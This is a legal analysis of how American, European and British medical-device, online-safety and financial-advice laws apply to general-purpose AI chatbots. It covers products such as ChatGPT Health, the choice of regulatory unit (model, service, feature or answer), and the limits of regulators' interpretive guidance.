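OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and the company promises to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and choose approaches to diet or exercise. It also says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not keep the product from counting as a medical device. OpenAI knows that users ask its ordinary chatbot about their health. In their view, releasing a health version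 without safeguards against diagnosis is a design choice, and therefore evidence that OpenAI intends the product to be used for diagnosis.

The FDA's regulation supports the argument about known use. The inference from missing safeguards to intent is weaker. A company may leave out a restriction because it wants people to use the product that way, but also because it cannot build a reliable one or because a blunt refusal would block harmless questions too. The tobacco companies faced a similar argument from foreseeable use, and the Supreme Court decided their case without ruling on it. Martin and Peile make a stronger argument when they contrast ChatGPT Health with an ordinary medical website, because ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's records.

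Some of OpenAI's stated functions also come closer to the device definition than others. Storing and displaying a user's records probably falls under another of the 2016 exclusions, which the FDA summarises as covering software that transfers, stores, converts or displays data. Explaining what a cholesterol test measures is general information. Telling a user what their own high reading means is harder to place outside the definition. The decision-support exclusion does not apply because the user is a patient, and explaining an abnormal result is not obviously "unrelated" to diagnosis. OpenAI would have to rely on its disclaimer and argue that helping someone understand a result is different from diagnosing a disease. A doctor might accept that distinction for a mildly raised reading, but would find it unconvincing if the assistant said that the result suggested diabetes.

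If a company offered the same product in the EU with the same description, a regulator would consider both the promise to interpret test results and the disclaimer. *Snitem* would be relevant because the software uses a particular patient's data. The word "Health" in the name would not be enough to make the product a medical device, since a wellness product could use it too.

Martin and Peile treat Amazon's Health AI differently because it has direct ties to a regulated health care business. Those ties may well protect patients, who can move from the chatbot to a clinician. But section 201(h) has no exception for software that belongs to a clinic. If the assistant makes a recommendation directly to a patient, it fails the third condition for decision support even if a doctor is available afterwards.

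### Chatbots for mental health

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health devices that use generative AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), questions arose in that discussion about how to distinguish wellness products from low-risk devices that the FDA chooses not to regulate and from higher-risk devices that it does regulate.

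Whether the FDA's wellness guidance covers a product depends largely on the wording of its claims. Software marketed to relieve stress is a wellness product. The guidance also allows a claim that software tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle, even though the claim names a condition. It does not cover a product claimed to treat an anxiety disorder. This approach is workable for a meditation app that plays the same recordings to everyone. But a chatbot sold for stress relief may end up talking to someone with severe depression, and the FDA cannot tell from its advertising how it will respond.

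The revised guidance came out two months after the committee met and did not resolve the matter. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that developers and consumers still could not always tell when the wellness policy covered AI products, and that questions remained about generative AI in particular. It also described a pilot called TEMPO, in which the FDA plans to let selected digital health devices operate under enforcement discretion while it gathers data on their benefits and risks. The pilot could produce better evidence than a debate over advertising claims, but it covers digital health devices in general and does not decide which chatbots are devices.

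### Request (e)

In request (e), the user uploads a photograph of a mole and the imaginary assistant gives an opinion on whether it looks cancerous. Neither American exclusion applies. The wellness exclusion does not cover an opinion about a disease, and the other is unavailable because the user is not a health professional and the assistant is analysing a medical image. The FDA counts a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for that purpose. One of the agency's examples of a device is software that analyses an image of a skin lesion and identifies whether the lesion is malignant or benign.

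The company's defence is that it never intended this use. It markets the assistant for everyday questions and does not mention medicine. That defence is fairly strong if its staff had no particular reason to expect photographs of moles. It is weaker if the company's records show that users send thousands of them a week, and weaker still if its engineers trained the model on labelled pictures of skin cancer and measured its accuracy. The FDA could use all of this as evidence of objective intent, though Makary's remarks suggest that it would not rush to do so without signs of serious harm.

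In the EU and Britain the same assistant is probably outside the device rules, because nothing the company has published gives it a medical purpose. But if the company announced a new model by claiming that the assistant now spots melanoma as well as a dermatologist does, a regulator could treat the claim as a promotional statement of medical purpose and bring the assistant within the rules. In the EU, Rule 11 would then put the software in at least class IIa, and quite possibly in class III, because a person could die if the assistant dismissed their melanoma as harmless.

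## Classifying the model, the service, the feature or the single answer

Before a regulator can decide whether a chatbot fits a definition, it has to decide what it is classifying. In request (e), the assistant as a whole is a general helper with no stated medical purpose, but its opinion on the user's mole looks very much like a diagnosis. Lawyers who seem to disagree about what a definition means are sometimes applying it to different things.

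There are four main candidates:

- The model is the trained program that produces text or images. Its maker may use it in several products and license it to other companies.
- The service is what a company offers to users under its own name, such as an app with accounts and terms of use.
- A feature is one part of a service, such as web search, group chat or image generation.
- An answer is one reply to one user.

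Whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers a company depends on the service it provides, and the company's duties then depend on individual pieces of content. American courts apply Section 230 to particular pieces of information, which for a chatbot usually means an answer. Device law classifies software functions, which are closest to features. British financial law classifies what an adviser communicates.

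The EU's Digital Services Act applies to services, but the European Commission has sometimes singled out a feature. The Commission called WhatsApp "a hybrid service" in *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) because only the Channels feature was a platform. It later called ChatGPT a hybrid too, but according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, its decision does not appear to separate the chatbot's functions. OpenAI has described the designation more narrowly. Its spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* that "ChatGPT search" operates as a search service, referring to the feature rather than the whole product.

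The EU's AI Act regulates models directly, which few older statutes do. Since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Next Web reports that the risks singled out include nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models and autonomous hacking. A teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot is not among them, and it would be hard to assess from the model alone because it varies with who uses the service and how the company has designed it.

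### Products that are only partly medical devices

A hospital's software may both send invoices and calculate radiation doses. Regulators in the United States and the EU have written rules for such software, and they classify its parts separately.

The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), which is not binding, defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". Software that its maker intends to store, transfer and analyse data therefore has three functions. Under the 2016 amendments to US device law, the FDA may not regulate a non-device software function as a device just because the same product also has a device function. But it may assess how the non-device function affects the device function. For example, the FDA does not regulate a general-purpose computing platform, but it can consider whether the platform makes a medical app less safe.

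The manufacturer first assesses whether the other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the device function and, if it does, whether the effect could be harmful. It must document every effect, but when it seeks authorisation it only needs to tell the FDA about possible harms and any benefits it wants to mention on the label. The FDA recommends keeping the functions as separate as possible to make the device function easier to review independently. Its listed possible signs of a problem include shared code, shared memory, a shared screen, and a device function that relies on the other function's results.

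A general-purpose assistant uses the same model to translate a menu and to assess a photograph of a mole, and both answers appear in the same window. The company could build a separate mole checker with its own fixed model and seek FDA authorisation for it. The FDA would then review the checker, but a user who uploaded the photograph to the ordinary chat would still get an opinion that the agency had never reviewed.

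The EU's approach is similar. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, sets it out in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). The guidance divides software into modules. Only those with a medical purpose must comply with the device rules, but the combination has to be safe. The manufacturer draws the boundaries and must tell users which parts carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

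A manufacturer cannot use those boundaries to keep an essential part out of the assessment. If a medical module needs a non-medical function to work, that function belongs in the overall intended purpose. If the module runs through another program's interface, its maker must assess the interface even though the other program is not a device. So a company that added a diagnostic module to its assistant and used the ordinary chat to collect symptoms would have to show that the chat collected them reliably.

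The guidance also states that risk of harm is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a medical device. A dangerous answer about a mole therefore does not make an assistant a medical device, although adding a feature with a medical purpose could.

### Combined services in the UK

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service that includes a search engine and also lets users encounter each other's content is a user-to-user service. The exception is a service whose only user content is of certain limited kinds, such as emails, text messages, one-to-one voice calls and comments on the provider's own material, which counts as a search service. The Act uses the term "combined service" for a regulated user-to-user service that includes a search engine open to the public. An assistant with web search and a group chat would normally be a combined service, provided that the company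 controls the search engine.

The UK's Online Safety Act applies separate duties to each part of a "combined service", meaning a user-to-user service that includes a public search engine. Under sections 7 and 8, the provider has a search service's duties for the search engine and a user-to-user service's duties for the rest. Neither set of duties covers pornography that the provider itself publishes, which has separate rules in Part 5. A private answer that the model writes without searching can fall outside all three sets of rules.

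One duty might still cover a private reply. Section 10 requires user-to-user services to manage the risk that somebody will use them to commit a priority offence or to help with one, and this duty applies to the whole service, including its design. If a fraudster uses an assistant's private chat to write scam messages, the messages are not yet user-generated content. But if the assistant also has a group chat, it is a user-to-user service, and the fraudster has arguably used it to help with a priority offence. Ofcom's view that private replies made without a search are outside the illegal content duties implies a narrower reading. The section's heading gives that reading some support because it refers only to illegal content, but the duty is worded more broadly.

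### Conversations that move into scope

Financial law applies to an activity, so a conversation can become regulated partway through. The FCA's regulatory perimeter guidance, *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment*, gives the example of a firm that discusses the merits of investing in Japan rather than Europe. This is generic advice, but if the firm then identifies a particular Japanese share, the earlier discussion also becomes part of the regulated activity.

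The status of a chatbot's answer can therefore depend on a later one. A reply such as "Yes, the second one" is a recommendation only in light of the messages before it, so the conversation seems a better unit to classify than the single answer. The review that Mills recommended would look at "conversational journeys", in the words of Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). But some assistants remember earlier conversations. If a user mentions their salary in March and the assistant uses it to recommend a fund in June, the recommendation is based on the user's circumstances, but someone reading only the June conversation could not tell.

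### How each unit works for a general-purpose assistant

A rule that classifies the whole service is the easiest to apply, and a company cannot avoid it by moving a harmful function to another tab. But it also imposes the same duties on harmless uses. If request (e) made the entire assistant a medical device, its maker might need the FDA's permission to release a new model that mainly improved its translations.

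The regulatory burden depends on the duties imposed as well as the unit being classified. The Online Safety Act covers whole services but requires only "proportionate" measures, taking into account the risks the company has found and its size and capacity. But the company must assess the risks again before any significant change to a service's design or operation, which could happen often for an assistant whose model changes every few months. Such duties are tolerable for a service that people mostly use to write emails, but a requirement to prove safety and effectiveness for every use would be too heavy.

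Classifying features puts the duties closer to the risk, but it gives companies a reason to redesign their products. Sometimes the legislature wants this, because a company that blocks pornography to avoid age checks has also stopped showing it to children. In request (a), however, the British company could leave the Online Safety Act's scope by removing web search, as long as its assistant had no sharing features and could not generate pornography. Web search had nothing to do with the encouragement to self-harm, and removing it might make the assistant's other answers worse. A feature is therefore a good unit to classify only if it contributes to the harm that the statute is meant to prevent.

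The single answer is the most precise unit, and it suits a court deciding whether one user deserves compensation. It is much less useful to a company that needs to know before launch whether it needs a licence. Suppose a developer trains its assistant not to recommend investments and succeeds 99.9% of the time. If users ask ten million questions about investments a year, the assistant still makes 10,000 recommendations, and the developer cannot identify them in advance. The developer can estimate the rate by testing, but British financial law sets no rate below which a recommendation stops counting as advice. The developer would have to argue that it was not advising by way of business.

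Classifying the model would put the duties on the company best able to retrain it. But most of the statutes depend on facts such as whether there are age checks, group chat or advertising, and a model by itself has none of these. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains, for example, that Ofcom's power to act over Grok depended on Grok being built into X.

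A regulator can use more than one unit of classification. It could classify the service to decide which company is responsible, attach particular duties to risky features, and treat individual answers as evidence of whether the safeguards work. The EU's systemic risk rules come fairly close to this for designated services, although the dispute over answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web shows that the boundaries of the service still matter.

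### One model, two companies

When one company trains a model and another, the deployer, builds a companion app on it, the statutes differ in how they divide responsibility between the two companies.

The Online Safety Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a service and nearly always allows only one. Under section 226, the provider of a user-to-user service is the entity that controls who can use the user-to-user part, "and that entity alone". The deployer meets this test because it runs the accounts. The provider of a search service is the entity that controls the search engine's operations. The deployer again has the better claim if it decides when the app searches and what instructions the model receives, but the model's maker may run the computers that generate every response. The Act does not let Ofcom divide the duty between them.

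For a service that is neither of these, such as a private generator of pornographic images, the provider is whoever controls what the service publishes or displays. Section 226 treats anyone who makes an automated tool available on the service as controlling what the tool generates, so the deployer cannot deny control over an unexpected picture by blaming the model.

Criminal law can apply more directly to the people behind a tool. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 created offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and that these offences apply to individuals as well as companies.

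In finance, FCA guidance that jli05 (2024) reproduces in *PERG 8.30.5 on advisory* covers software that tells people to buy, sell or hold particular investments. A buy, sell or hold signal is generally advice by the person responsible for providing the software, unless users must set the parameters and enter the information with enough control that the signal is really their own. A user who asks for every fund with charges below 0.2% has arguably set the parameters, while someone who types "what should I buy?" has not.

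The deployer seems most likely to be the person responsible, though the guidance predates language models and a maker that runs the model for the deployer could also qualify. A bank that deploys the model remains accountable for the advice. Mills found that no firm wanted to change the rules that make senior managers accountable, but warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on their suppliers. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, he suggested that, in the longer term, the FCA ask the government for stronger powers under two regimes, one of which covers critical suppliers.

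Duties under medical device law depend on who claims or intends the medical purpose. A deployer that advertises its app as a skin cancer checker takes on the manufacturer's duties, while a model maker that offers a general tool may have none. The deployer must then account for a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect. Other companies in the chain can also have duties, such as the operators of app platforms, which EU guidance from 2025 treats as "economic operators", according to Mondaq's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws*.

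Australia's 2024 standard also puts most duties on the deployer and few on a company that supplies a model to other businesses. Section 230, by contrast, treats a company as a content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content, so both the maker and the deployer could lose immunity for the same answer.

Most of these rules lean towards holding the deployer responsible, which makes sense for age checks, advertising and access to the service, but less so for a fault in the model. The deployer may be able to filter the fault, but only the maker can correct it for every app that uses the model.

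### The five requests compared

The table uses British law for online safety and financial advice. For medical devices, it shows the American and European results where they differ. The entries are based on an assistant that has no sharing features and searched the web only for request (b).

| | Online safety | Financial advice | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | The service, then each piece of content | What the adviser communicates | The software function |
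| **(a) Encouragement to self-harm** | Outside the duties: no search and no second user | Outside: no investment | Outside: no medical purpose |
| **(b) Health answer from the web** | Inside: the answer is probably search content, though a mistake is seldom illegal | Outside: no investment | Probably outside if the answer is general; similar to (e) if it concerns the user's own symptoms |
| **(c) Image posted on a social network** | Inside once posted, but the duties fall on the network; before that, only if pornographic | Outside: no investment | Outside: no medical purpose |
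| **(d) Naming a fund to buy** | Outside the duties: no search and no second user | Disputed: the answer recommends a particular investment, but the FCA considers general-purpose tools outside | Outside: no medical purpose |
| **(e) Opinion on a mole** | Outside the duties: no search and no second user | Outside: no investment | US: uncertain, depending on evidence of the maker's intent. EU and Britain: probably outside, because the maker claims no medical purpose |

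The online safety test gives the same result for (a), (d) and (e), although the harms have little in common, because it depends on where content comes from and the company's own model produced the words in all three cases. The test therefore fails where the company has the most control over what the user reads.

The financial test can apply to advice that is given privately or written by a machine, but advice outside the regulated activity can also cause harm. If an assistant tells a 58-year-old to move all their savings out of shares and into cash, and neither of them has named an investment, the advice is generic and therefore unregulated. It could still cost the user far more than a poor choice between two index funds.

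A test based on a product's declared purpose fails when people use the product for something its maker never claimed. An AI assistant's design is consistent with almost any purpose, so its classification depends heavily on the maker's description, which the maker can write with the statute in mind.

The tests fail in different places, so changing one statute will not fix the others. If Parliament extended the online safety duties to every private answer, Ofcom could act on request (a). Ofcom would also become responsible for the opinion on the mole, but the illegal content duties contain no standard for judging whether a diagnosis is right.

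## Interpretive guidance and its legal limits

When it is unclear whether a statute covers a chatbot, a regulator can publish its own reading of the statute, known as interpretive guidance, without waiting for the legislature. Firms then change their products, contracts or advertising to fit. A court may later decide that the reading was wrong, by which time firms may have relied on it for years.

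In practice, guidance can matter more to firms than the statute does. Caws (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Perimeter Guidance on Regulated Activities (PERG)*, calls the FCA's perimeter manual one of regulatory lawyers' favourite parts of its Handbook, because it is clearer than the legislation it explains. A firm that relies on the manual alone takes the risk that the FCA has misread the law.

### From open letters to individual rulings

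Regulators publish their views in several forms.

| Instrument | Speed and consultation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's open letters and statements on scope | Quick, with no formal consultation | Ofcom's view, which binds no court |
| The FCA's perimeter manual | Slower; the FCA consulted on its changes for cryptoassets, for example | Does not bind courts, but the FCA treats firms that follow it as compliant |
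| The FCA's individual guidance | A firm asks about its own case | Similar, but only for that firm and the facts it gave |
| The FDA's draft guidance | The FDA invites comments before deciding | A proposal |
| The FDA's final guidance | Usually follows comments on a draft | Binds neither the public nor the FDA |
| The FDA's warning letters | No public consultation | The FDA's view of one firm's conduct |

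The FDA has the most detailed procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), it must normally publish a draft and consider comments before it adopts a new interpretation or makes a significant change to an old one. Minor changes take effect immediately. The FDA can also skip the draft stage if prior consultation is "not feasible or appropriate", but must then invite comments once the guidance is in force. It did not ask for comments before it revised its guidance on medical software and wellness products in January 2026.

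Warning letters do not count as guidance under these rules, and the FDA may not use them to announce new expectations to a broad audience for the first time. The distinction is hard to maintain. For example, the FDA addressed its letter about blood pressure estimates only to WHOOP, but the letter would have been relevant to any other maker of a similar wristband.

### What a firm can rely on

The FCA explains in *PERG 1 Introduction to the Perimeter Guidance manual* that its guidance represents its own views and "does not bind the courts". If a firm follows the guidance in the circumstances it describes, the FCA will treat the firm as having complied. The firm's customers, however, can still argue that it needed authorisation and that its contracts with them are therefore unenforceable. The guidance may help the firm, because a judge can consider it when deciding whether it would be fair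 to enforce the contract anyway.

The maker of the imaginary assistant might rely on the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose tools are not receiving regulated advice. The FCA put that view in its perimeter report rather than the manual, so the manual's promise does not clearly cover it. The FCA's enforcement guide, as it stood in early 2025, contained a wider promise not to act against anyone who had done what the regulator said. But if the user in request (d) bought the fund, lost money and sued, a judge would have to interpret Article 53 independently.

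A company could ask the FCA for guidance on its own product. According to the FCA's *SUP 9.4 Reliance on individual guidance*, how far a firm can rely on the answer depends on factors such as how formal the exchange was and whether the firm disclosed everything relevant. The answer lapses if circumstances change so that its premises no longer hold. This is a serious drawback for a company that replaces its model every few months, because a new model may recommend funds that the old one would not discuss.

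Guidance can also fall behind the law. In the introduction to its perimeter manual, last updated in March 2026, the FCA says that the manual does not yet cover targeted support, which began that April. A firm would not have learned from the manual how a chatbot fitted the new regime.

The FDA promises less than the FCA. Its guidance creates no enforceable rights. Companies may use another approach if it complies with the statute, although few would want to explain to the agency why they did. FDA staff can also depart from the guidance, but only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. The agency may not use words such as "must" or "required" in guidance unless it is describing an existing legal requirement.

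Ofcom's codes of practice have more force than its letters, because a company that takes the measures in a code counts as having complied with the duty concerned. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Motion to Regret*, 2025), a speaker complained that this makes the codes "a ceiling, not a floor", since companies have no reason to do more. The codes set out how a regulated company should behave, but they don't determine whether the Act regulates it. Ofcom's statements on chatbots address whether the Act applies, but offer no equivalent protection. A company that Ofcom has described as outside the Act could still be regulated if Ofcom, or a court, took a different view.

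### Permission that a regulator can withdraw

Enforcement discretion, a regulator's choice not to enforce its rules against certain products, can be sensible because it lets the regulator concentrate on serious risks and avoid imposing duties that do not suit a new product. But the product's legal status stays the same, so the regulator can later decide to enforce the rules without any change in the law.

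American laboratories relied on such a concession for decades. Some of them design and run their own diagnostic tests, including tests for genetic mutations that raise the risk of breast cancer. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, recounts that after Congress overhauled device law in 1976, the FDA generally did not enforce the law against these tests. Most were then simple tests that a single hospital laboratory ran by hand in small numbers. Laboratories later developed complex genetic tests and marketed them nationwide under the same policy.

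The FDA proposed to end the policy in 2014 but did not finalise the plan. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in the device requirements over four years. The agency estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades. It said it would still not enforce the requirements for some categories of test, but this commitment, like the earlier policy, was not binding.

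The laboratories sued, and in March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the rule. One of his objections was that if the FDA was right about the statute, almost the whole industry had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years. Violations can be crimes, and the laboratories' only protection was a policy that the FDA thought it could revoke "at any time". The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally rescinded the rule that September.

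WHOOP's blood pressure feature now depends on the same kind of concession, as does software that gives doctors a single recommendation. A stricter FDA commissioner could reverse either policy. The companies could not count on winning in court as the laboratories did, because the judge based his decision on the definition of a device, not on any right to continued leniency.

### American courts after *Loper Bright*

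Until 2024, American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after the 1984 case that established it. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now use their "independent judgment" to decide whether an agency has acted within its authority (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

Judge Jordan cited *Loper Bright* in the laboratory case, according to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025). The FDA argued that the chemicals, instruments and other articles used in a test together formed a "test system", which was a device no matter who made it. The judge replied that the words in the definition of a device, such as "instrument", "machine" and "implant", all refer to physical objects, whereas a laboratory test is a professional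 service. A radiologist uses an X-ray machine but does not become a device manufacturer by reading the X-ray. He also pointed out that Congress had passed separate laws on laboratories, which would have been largely pointless if the FDA already had authority over their tests.

*Loper Bright* may not have changed the outcome, because the judge thought the statute's plain text settled the matter, and even under *Chevron* an agency could not override plain text. The case is better evidence that judges now feel free to examine an agency's theory from scratch, and that an agency's past hesitation counts against it. In the judge's account, the FDA claimed no authority over these tests until 1992, although the agency said it had claimed it since 1977.

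National Law Review's *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule* (2025) suggests that the ruling invites challenges to the FDA's regulation of other services as devices. A chatbot company could argue that it, too, sells a service and not a physical object. But the 2016 exclusions make this argument difficult, because Congress would not have needed them if no software could be a device. The company would also struggle to compare its model to a radiologist, because Judge Jordan's reasoning depended on trained people doing the work.

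In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* when it struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The rules depended on classifying broadband as a telecommunications service instead of an information service. The commission had switched between the two classifications under successive administrations, and courts had deferred to both. An American agency that reclassified chatbots after a change of president could no longer expect courts to do the same.

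### Courts in Britain and the EU

British and European courts never had a doctrine like *Chevron*, so they decide for themselves what a statute means. The FCA's *Brexit* explains that EU financial authorities such as ESMA can issue guidelines on EU law, but that these are not legally binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided for itself how to classify Uber's service and the software in *Snitem*.

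Meta is challenging in the High Court how Ofcom interpreted "qualifying worldwide revenue" under the Online Safety Act, the figure that determines a company's fees and its maximum fine. Meta argues that Ofcom's reading goes further than Parliament intended (The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*). Ofcom contends that it followed the plain words of the Act, according to the 5Rights Foundation, a children's charity that gave evidence in support of Ofcom. Mr Justice Chamberlain brought the hearing forward from November 2026 (High Court's *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026)). In October, Meta told the court that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude" (Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*). The court does not appear to have given judgment yet.

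That month Meta, X and TikTok also asked a court to strike down Ofcom's "extremely onerous" demands for data about their content moderation, according to Law360's *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*. Neither dispute concerns chatbots, but they show what might follow if Ofcom tried to fine a large AI company based on an ambitious reading of "user-generated content". Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that its head of legal was in court that week, one of two people facing 50 lawyers.

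### Whether Ofcom reads its Act too narrowly

In July 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into the Online Safety Act, citing evidence that the Act was "not working as well as it should". The inquiry's subjects included Ofcom's interpretation of the Act, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny*.

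Several people who helped shape the Act gave evidence to the committee on 3 November. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, said the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the duty-of-care model behind the Act, had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions. She noticed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as removing illegal content and checking ages.

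Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, made a more precise complaint about section 10, which covers platforms' duties on illegal content. According to Collins, Ofcom had told the committee that platforms have no obligation to search proactively for illegal content, although the Act requires them to prevent users from encountering it. He contrasted the Act with Canada's new Safe Social Media Act, which expressly rules out a duty to scan, and argued that the British Parliament could have excluded such a duty but did not.

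Graham Smith, a lawyer who has long criticised the Act's design, gives the main answer to these complaints. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), he argues that people and companies must be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them, a principle of the rule of law and of the European Convention on Human Rights. He rejects giving Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel" to use against any technology company that displeases it. The principle also protects users, because a company that is unsure of its duties may remove lawful speech to be safe.

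Smith adds that the Act reaches far beyond large social networks. The government estimated that it would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, and that 80% of the 25,000 in the UK had fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a forum cannot pay lawyers, as a large company can, to work out what a vague duty means. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) had made a similar criticism of Ofcom's plan for larger platforms to assess and adopt detection technology. Ofcom called the plan "principles-based", but Smith questioned whether it was just vague. Ofcom also faces criticism for demanding too little automated detection.

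Ofcom's own reply mostly concerns speed. It told the Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond before it decides. In October its online safety director followed up with a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), suggesting new powers, including court orders against sites that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again. By then Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, but only two providers had paid, £135,000 in total. The letter did not address which services the Act covers. Cheshire came closer when he told MPs that Ofcom might ask the government for more powers if it reached the limits of the Act, but would not take "stupid" risks in important legal cases.

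Wright and Collins have a good argument about duties that Parliament wrote in broad terms. If the Act requires companies to prevent something, Ofcom can ask for more than a complaints button, and it can publish its reading in advance so that nobody is surprised. Smith's objection is then weaker, though a court could still reject the reading. Wright and Collins's argument helps much less with chatbots, where the difficulty lies in definitions. A private conversation between one person and a machine does not involve "another user", so even a more ambitious Ofcom could not apply its illegal content duties to request (a).

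Ofcom reads the Act broadly in treating everything a user-made chatbot character writes as user-generated content, but narrowly in leaving private replies outside section 10. The Lords committee had not published a report by mid-November.

### Cryptoassets and enforcement without guidance

A regulator can also leave firms to infer its views from the cases it brings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this for years with cryptoassets.

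The SEC had to decide whether a token sale was an "investment contract", a kind of security under American law. The test comes from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove and contracts to tend the trees. Under *Howey*, an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The test suits a start-up that sells tokens and promises to build a network that will make them valuable. It is much harder to apply years later, when the network runs without the start-up and strangers trade the tokens with each other.

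SEC staff published a framework for digital assets in 2019, but the agency mostly applied the *Howey* test case by case through enforcement. Firms had to "divine the rules of the road" from those cases, according to Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Issues Landmark Interpretation Classifying Crypto Assets Under Federal Securities Laws*.

A court decides each case on real facts, and its ruling has a legal force that guidance lacks. But each defendant learns what the law required only after it has acted, and firms with slightly different products may learn little from the result. Settlements clarify the law even less, because no judge has to rule on the disputed point.

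On 17 March 2026 the SEC replaced the 2019 framework with a formal interpretation, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) joined. It sorts cryptoassets into five groups: digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* notes that the agencies named 18 major cryptocurrencies as examples of digital commodities. A token that is not itself a security can still be part of an investment contract if someone sells it in the way *Howey* describes. The agencies concluded that "airdrops", in which a project gives tokens away, involve no investment of money and so fall outside the *Howey* test, according to Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets*.

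Jenner & Block describes the interpretation as binding on the two agencies, unlike the earlier staff guidance. It does not bind judges, as SEC staff acknowledged, and *Howey* remains the law. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework* says it is unknown how much weight courts will give the interpretation after *Loper Bright*. An investor who sues a token's seller can therefore argue that the SEC is wrong. The law firm Davis Polk considers the main unsettled question to be when, and for how long, a token that is not a security is subject to an investment contract. The SEC asked for comments on the interpretation and may still refine it or make formal rules.

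AI companies could also face enforcement before guidance. Ofcom's case against Novi may show how it classifies companion characters before it publishes detailed guidance on them, and the FDA pursued WHOOP before rewriting its wellness policy. The SEC's experience also shows how much a regulator can change its interpretation without a change in the statute. Firms that benefit from a new interpretation therefore have little assurance that it will last.

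Britain took a slower route with cryptoassets, writing new regulations that will cover certain activities from 25 October 2027. The FCA consulted on perimeter guidance to explain them. Firms had to wait years for this regime, but the guidance will interpret provisions written for their products.

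## Amending the statute and delegating the power to amend it

Guidance from Ofcom could not bring request (a) under the UK's illegal content duties, so the Act would have to change. Legislatures sometimes narrow a statute, as Congress did in 2016 when it removed some medical software from the definition of a device. The British government wanted to broaden its Act, and it asked Parliament for the power to write new definitions later instead of asking it to pass them.

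### From a minister's question to an Act

In the Commons in November 2025, an MP raised the case of chatbots that prompt young people to harm themselves. The minister replied that the Online Safety Act covered some chatbots and that the secretary of state had commissioned work on any gaps. On 10 December Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, asked MPs to point out gaps. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act’s gaps* that he also defended the existing approach of regulating AI sector by sector. Ofcom showed the main gap that month when it explained which chatbots the Act leaves out.

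After the Grok scandal, the prime minister said on 16 February 2026 that no platform would get a "free pass" on safety (MLex, *No platform, AI chatbot will get 'free pass' on safety*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin, the government promised to move quickly to put chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties. Two weeks later it tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, a long bill that also dealt with antisocial behaviour, extradition and abortion. The ministers responsible wrote to the opposition that work with Ofcom showed the Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services" (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026).

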